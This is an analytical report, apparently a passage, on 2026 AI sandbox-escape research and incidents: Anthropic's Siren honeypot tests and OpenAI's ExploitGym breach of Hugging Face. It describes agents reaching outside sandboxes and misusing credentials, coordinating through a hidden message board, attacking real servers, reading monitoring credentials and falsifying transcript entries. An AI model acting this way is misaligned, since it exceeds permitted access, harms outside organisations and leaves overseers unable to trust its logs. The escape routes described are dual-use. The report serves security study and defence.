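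Siren records whether the model looked or tried to reach outside the sandbox, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. Suppose the developer's agent needs a database password that isn't in the project. If it used a sandbox flaw to look through her home folder, that would count as reaching outside. If it found her administrator password there and used it to run commands on the database, that would probably be misaligned use, unless her instructions could reasonably be read as allowing it.

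| Models | Looked or reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 21 to 32% | 0.6 to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Higher than the recent models | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5 | Higher than the recent models | 25.8% |

Several news reports mistake the right-hand column for the share of escapes. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* says that the 5.5 models left the sandbox in 0.6 to 1.6% of cases, and the Russian article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) makes the same mistake about escape attempts. Anthropic's own announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), says that recent models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32% of cases. The wrong figures therefore understate, by a factor of at least 13, how often these models test a boundary.

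The two columns together show that recent models misused what they found in only about 2 to 8% of the scenarios in which they looked or reached outside the sandbox. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, convinced that the task permits this. Anthropic interprets such cases as the model putting its task ahead of security.

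Anthropic's wording may have caused some of the exits. The researchers reran the scenarios with parts of the tempting text removed. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that phrases about searching widely or about permissions may have prompted models to go outside. An instruction to search everywhere can lead a model to search beyond the intended limits. The finding is still a useful warning because developers could easily write such an instruction themselves.

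Anthropic had added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but according to Infobae, the company says this doesn't fully explain why misuse fell so far with Mythos 5.2.

### Models that suspect a test

The models often suspected that they were being tested. According to Clubic, Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in 67% of scenarios. The four recent models did so in 43 to 67% of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The models that misused the bait least were also the most suspicious. Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion made them more careful or whether the same training produced both traits.

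Siren underestimates how often models would leave a real sandbox if suspecting a test makes them more careful, and overestimates it if suspicion makes them less careful. According to the Russian article, O'Rahilly said that other Anthropic experiments suggest Claude may respect limits better when it thinks a situation is real. In its review of real incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

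Hiding a test from an agent is hard. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on their own platform. Despite the researchers' initial precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

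Siren's design has other limits. Anthropic wrote the scenarios, generated the tempting text with its own model and tested only its own models, so it had a commercial interest in a good result, though it did publish the unfavourable 25.8% figure. Anthropic had also trained recent models to stay within boundaries, so they may do better on scenarios that resemble that training than on unfamiliar ones. The 1,700 scenarios share 26 sandboxes, which makes them weaker evidence than 1,700 unrelated tests. Anthropic ran them without its products' safeguards and warns that the rates are not estimates of behaviour in real use.

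A review of ordinary test records is less artificial, though it gives no rates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for escapes in recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the company found no model that had broken the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find models using various configuration mistakes. Automated monitors did the searching, so the review could have missed some cases.

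### Written rules and a way to report problems

Anthropic also tested ways to make models leave the sandbox less often. The simplest was to describe the sandbox in the model's standing instructions and add six rules. Among other things, the rules forbid reading the host's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to destinations that aren't allowed. If the task needs access the model doesn't have, the model must stop and say so.

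| Measure | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | 68 to 96% fewer exits |
| Tool for reporting a weakness | Exits fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| Reporting tool and a tool for viewing earlier reports | Recent models left in 1.1 to 10% of scenarios |
| Rules, tools and a check on each command | No misaligned use by five models, 0.1% by Mythos 5 |

With written rules alone, the recent models left the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. The rules cut exits by at least 68%, so Mythos 5 must have left in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more without them. Written rules seem to work best on models that already left fairly rarely without them.

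The reporting tool gives the model an alternative to exploiting the flaw or abandoning the task. Its effect is measured in percentage points, so it can't be compared directly with the 68 to 96%. The largest fall, 33 points, must have been in an older model, because the recent ones started at 32% or less.

The command check in the last row is the second model that can handle approvals in Claude Code. The combined result is strong but doesn't rule out misuse. Even if a model completed 1,700 independent scenarios without misuse, the Wilson interval would still include a true misuse rate of up to about 0.2%. With the combination, two of the models also completed around 9% fewer tasks, according to Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*. Some of Siren's tasks can't be finished without leaving the sandbox, so the rules may have caused part of that drop by working as intended.

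Written rules worked much better here than in Jing's experiment, probably in part because he had disguised the dangerous commands. Siren's rules plainly list the forbidden actions, and an agent can usually detect when it is reading a file outside its workspace.

Siren also doesn't test what happens when an attacker has taken control of the model. Its tempting text contains no instruction to leave the sandbox, whereas an injected email could include one and add that the rules no longer apply. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic, in its documentation for managed agents, says model behaviour is not a security control. Rules are easy to add and worth having, but they don't fix the flaw in the sandbox. According to 杨's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), Anthropic says these measures can't replace correct configuration and patching.

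### Adding a boundary for a capable model

An operator who runs agents in a single container should assume that a capable model can exploit any well-known weakness in it. Correct settings and timely updates would have closed the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench without a second layer of isolation. But operators make mistakes, and a virtual machine around the container limits what one mistake exposes. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. They cite older NCSC guidance that makes a virtual machine the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Siren's weakened sandboxes included virtual machines, so the outer layer also needs correct settings and updates.

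Both research teams used nested sandboxes for their own protection, which suggests that they trusted the arrangement, but neither test measured how well the outer layer would withstand an attack. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four routes to the secret file that the researchers hadn't intended. Two of the routes used default login details for the virtual machine, which the researchers then removed. An operator who adds a virtual machine therefore has to secure its login as well as the container.

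A model's inclination to leave can also make two sandboxes fail together. The same model acts at both boundaries, so if it concludes that the task justifies leaving the first, it may reason the same way at the second. A prompt injection that overrides the written rules does so for every boundary that depends on the model's cooperation. Multiplying Siren's exit rate by itself would therefore underestimate how often a model leaves two weak sandboxes.

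Security also depends on what lies just outside the first boundary. Misuse in Siren required something useful within reach. If the developer's shell sandbox has a flaw and her mailbox token is in her home folder, an agent that looks outside can take the token. Moving the token to a credential broker would leave no token there to take. Recent models looked or reached outside far more often than they misused what they found, so removing useful material from the space around the sandbox should prevent some of the remaining harm.

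Neither SandboxEscapeBench nor Siren compares a single sandbox with two nested ones, but Siren's scenarios could be adapted to do so. The same model would do the same tasks first in one weak sandbox, then in a weak sandbox inside a sound one, and finally in one weak sandbox inside another. The last setup would show whether a model that has crossed one boundary is more likely to cross the next.

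## Sandbox failures in 2026

Anthropic planted the weaknesses in Siren, but in 2026 AI companies' agents also found real ones. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic then found that Claude had breached three organisations during the company's own tests. The Hugging Face incident is the best documented, because OpenAI and an outside team both published detailed reports on 26 August.

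### How OpenAI tried to isolate its agents

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the benchmark without its products' safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

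Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. The agents installed software through a package mirror built on JFrog's Artifactory.

The sandboxes were separate, and OpenAI intended no messages to pass between them. But the containers shared an Artifactory service, and many used the same login for it.

### A message board between separate sandboxes

During a training run in May, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own. The shared login let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

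OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, but agents soon found that they could store messages in folder names. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that storing messages this way took only the permissions an agent needs to install packages. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

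Most of the discussion concerned tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task. They held back because they assumed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

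METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. TechRadar's statement that the agents "used the answer key" is therefore misleading. METR found that by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

The message board made the separate containers a much weaker defence. When one agent found a weakness, hundreds of others could use it, including agents that might never have found it alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. When the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

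### From the package mirror to Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Other agents had already done so the day before, apparently without leaving their containers. A stronger sandbox engine would probably not have closed this route, because the flaw was in a service that every sandbox could use.

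The agents found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They used these to upload datasets that exploited flaws in the servers that processed them. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator rights across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

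They also ran code in a container at the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had left the container open to anyone and that Modal's own isolation had held (quoted in Willison, 2026).

On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. They used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of the container running Artifactory, then took over its cluster. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

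### When the incident began

Accounts of the incident give different start dates because they date different events. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), an essay by a Johns Hopkins cryptographer, dates the start to around April. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) repeats Hugging Face's first description of an attack "over a weekend". Hugging Face's later timeline, as Dubach summarises it, begins on 9 July.

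| Date | What happened for the first time | Account that starts there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents wrote a file to Artifactory | Probably Green |
| 12 May | An agent left a message for others | OpenAI, on the message board |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory | METR's official investigation period |
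| 7 to 8 July | Tests resumed after a rebuild, and agents got out again | OpenAI's summary and Greenblatt |
| 9 July | Hugging Face's records show agent activity | Dubach |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production servers | Axios |

OpenAI's list of events shows agents exploiting Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May. Its summary says they did so "starting on July 8", but that date applies only to the rebuilt service. It seems that the sandbox had failed by 26 May and that the chain of events leading to Hugging Face began on 8 July.

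METR's review period formally starts on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The evidence for the events of April and May therefore comes from OpenAI's account.

### When staff noticed

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of the problem four times before they contained it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

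On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had taken over the service. They rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The incident response leaders still didn't understand the importance of the message board. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the internet through it.

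The fourth alert came on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and connected them to Hugging Face the next day, about 55 days after its staff first saw the message board.

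Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate after it knew what to look for, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a live test. But the agents spent about three days outside the sandbox before they entered Hugging Face's production servers, so a prompt response to a good alert could have stopped them.

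### What outsiders could confirm

METR's findings support OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but not its account of how the sandbox failed. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the compromise, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. CrowdStrike, a security company advising OpenAI, checked key findings.

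The two reports seem to disagree about tampering with records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the agent had replaced a command or its result with a false one. In one test, the transcript showed an ordinary command, but a different one had run. All the cases METR found were small experiments, though it warns that it could have missed more elaborate ones. METR's finding is more convincing because METR describes specific false entries.

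In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls the companies' public explanations plausible but hard to verify. He understands why a company might not want to describe its sandbox in detail, but argues that outside scrutiny helps find flaws.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic says it found six runs in which Claude had compromised a real organisation. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

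Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment did have access because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. Willison says Irregular was hosting the environment. The limit existed only in the prompts, so there was no technical boundary for Claude to break.

Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise and got in through simple weaknesses, such as poor passwords. It attacked one company because it had the same name as the fictional target. In another run, Claude published a malicious package on the public Python registry, where automated scanners removed it after an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that installs new packages to check them.

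Willison also quotes an account of what appears to be a separate case linked to Irregular. In that test, the fictional target's name matched a real web address, the environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the model attacked the real site. Green mentions another incident in which Google's Gemini did mild damage to websites. According to Harvard Gazette, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests created fake online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies.

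### The name-lookup case

Green reports that in September, an OpenAI agent used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot, and the company responded by pausing further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. The case suggests that OpenAI had not closed every indirect route in the two months after the Hugging Face attack.

The last column of the next table is inference from how each boundary works. Nobody has tested these alternatives against the same agents.

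| Case | Boundary that failed | Cause | Separation that might have helped (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages | The separation between containers | Permitted service that all of them shared | A package mirror for each run |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet in July | The package mirror | Software flaw | A mirror filled in advance, with no outside connection |
| Agents enter Hugging Face | Servers that process uploaded files | Software flaws and exposed login details | Processing servers that hold no production keys |
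| Agents take over OpenAI's cluster | The container around the mirror | Known kernel flaw that OpenAI had not fixed | A virtual machine around the mirror, with no cluster keys inside |
| Claude breaches three organisations | The network limit around the test | Configuration | A second network block that Anthropic controls and checks |
| OpenAI's agent reaches a chatbot in September | The limit on name lookups | Probably a permitted service | A lookup server that accepts only approved names |

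### What OpenAI changed

After the July incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, required a microVM for every workload there and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. Its August report describes a longer-term design for high-risk code with two independent network limits, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. The design also requires isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service that the code can still reach.

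This plan addresses the causes better than stronger containers alone would. The microVM makes it harder for an agent to take over the host machine, and the changes to shared services target the route agents used to get out. The success of those changes depends on whether the two network limits are independent, since one overlooked service could defeat both. OpenAI reports no attack results for the completed design.

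In a preliminary test on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its Codex product could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its original level. Like the written rules in Siren, these instructions make a model less likely to leave the sandbox but don't repair it.

### Would a sound sandbox have held?

The chief executive of Coder, a sandbox vendor, argues in TechRadar that the escape is a "red herring". He says many sandboxes are badly built and a properly configured one would have led to a very different outcome. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if given suitable attack software. He thinks the incident is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

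Coder has a commercial interest in this view, but much of the evidence supports it. OpenAI gave many agents one login and left a published kernel flaw unfixed. It also restarted the tests before understanding how the agents were communicating. In Anthropic's case, there was no network limit.

Ptacek's claim about older models is harder to accept. He made it five weeks before the technical report came out. The report describes agents finding several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, whereas SandboxEscapeBench tested only known flaws.

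Timely updates wouldn't have fixed flaws that nobody knew about, but a better network layout could have made those flaws less useful to the agents. If the package mirror had held approved packages and had no outside connection, taking it over wouldn't have given the agents a direct route to the internet.

Other specialists doubt that ordinary sandboxes can contain a capable agent. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes that this use of a virtual machine "won't work" and quotes a tester who found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber could break out of a standard one. The tester blames the amount of code exposed to attack and notes that even a virtual display adds to it.

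The tester's claim is narrower because it concerns an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The claim partly supports using smaller virtual machines, such as Firecracker's, which have fewer devices to attack. Mickens also wants stronger sandboxes, and his research group has proposed new software and hardware to make escapes harder.

Stronger isolation doesn't solve every problem, though. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* argues that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a case like the Pillar ones, in which the agent alters a formatting tool in the project folder and the user's editor later runs the altered tool outside the sandbox.

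A sandbox around each personal agent wouldn't stop harmful instructions from spreading between agents, because they need to read messages to do their work. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green notes that OpenAI's agents left instructions for each other in the shared package store, and that these changed what the recipients did. Personal agents that exchange email or share documents have a similar channel. Green argues that this could make a worm possible, meaning a program that copies itself from one system to the next. OpenAI has shown that its models will pass on such self-copying instructions, but Green knew of no case outside the laboratory.

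The two sides are partly answering different questions. The incidents are strong evidence that these sandboxes were poor, but no well-built sandbox was tested against the same agents, so the incidents don't show whether one would have contained them. The closest case was the agent that already controlled its virtual machine but still couldn't contact the internet directly. That network limit worked against a very capable agent until the agent found a way around it.

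### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

None of these accounts says in how many runs a sandbox stopped a real escape attempt, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. METR says that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the message board were at most 6% of them. But the rest weren't necessarily contained. Many may never have looked for a way out, and any that did had the same weak package mirror.

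Anthropic's breach rate of about 0.004% (six in 141,006 runs) is misleading because only the runs with an accidental internet connection tested what Claude would do with one.

Nobody gave the same models the same tasks with separate mirrors or nested virtual machines, so there is also no comparison group. The conditions in July were unusual because OpenAI had removed safeguards, set tasks that require hacking and included many that no model could solve. A developer's coding agent would probably have less reason to attack its surroundings, though it may run in a weaker sandbox.

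Finally, people can report only the failures they notice. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, but the company did not find it until July, after another company's incident prompted it to search its records.
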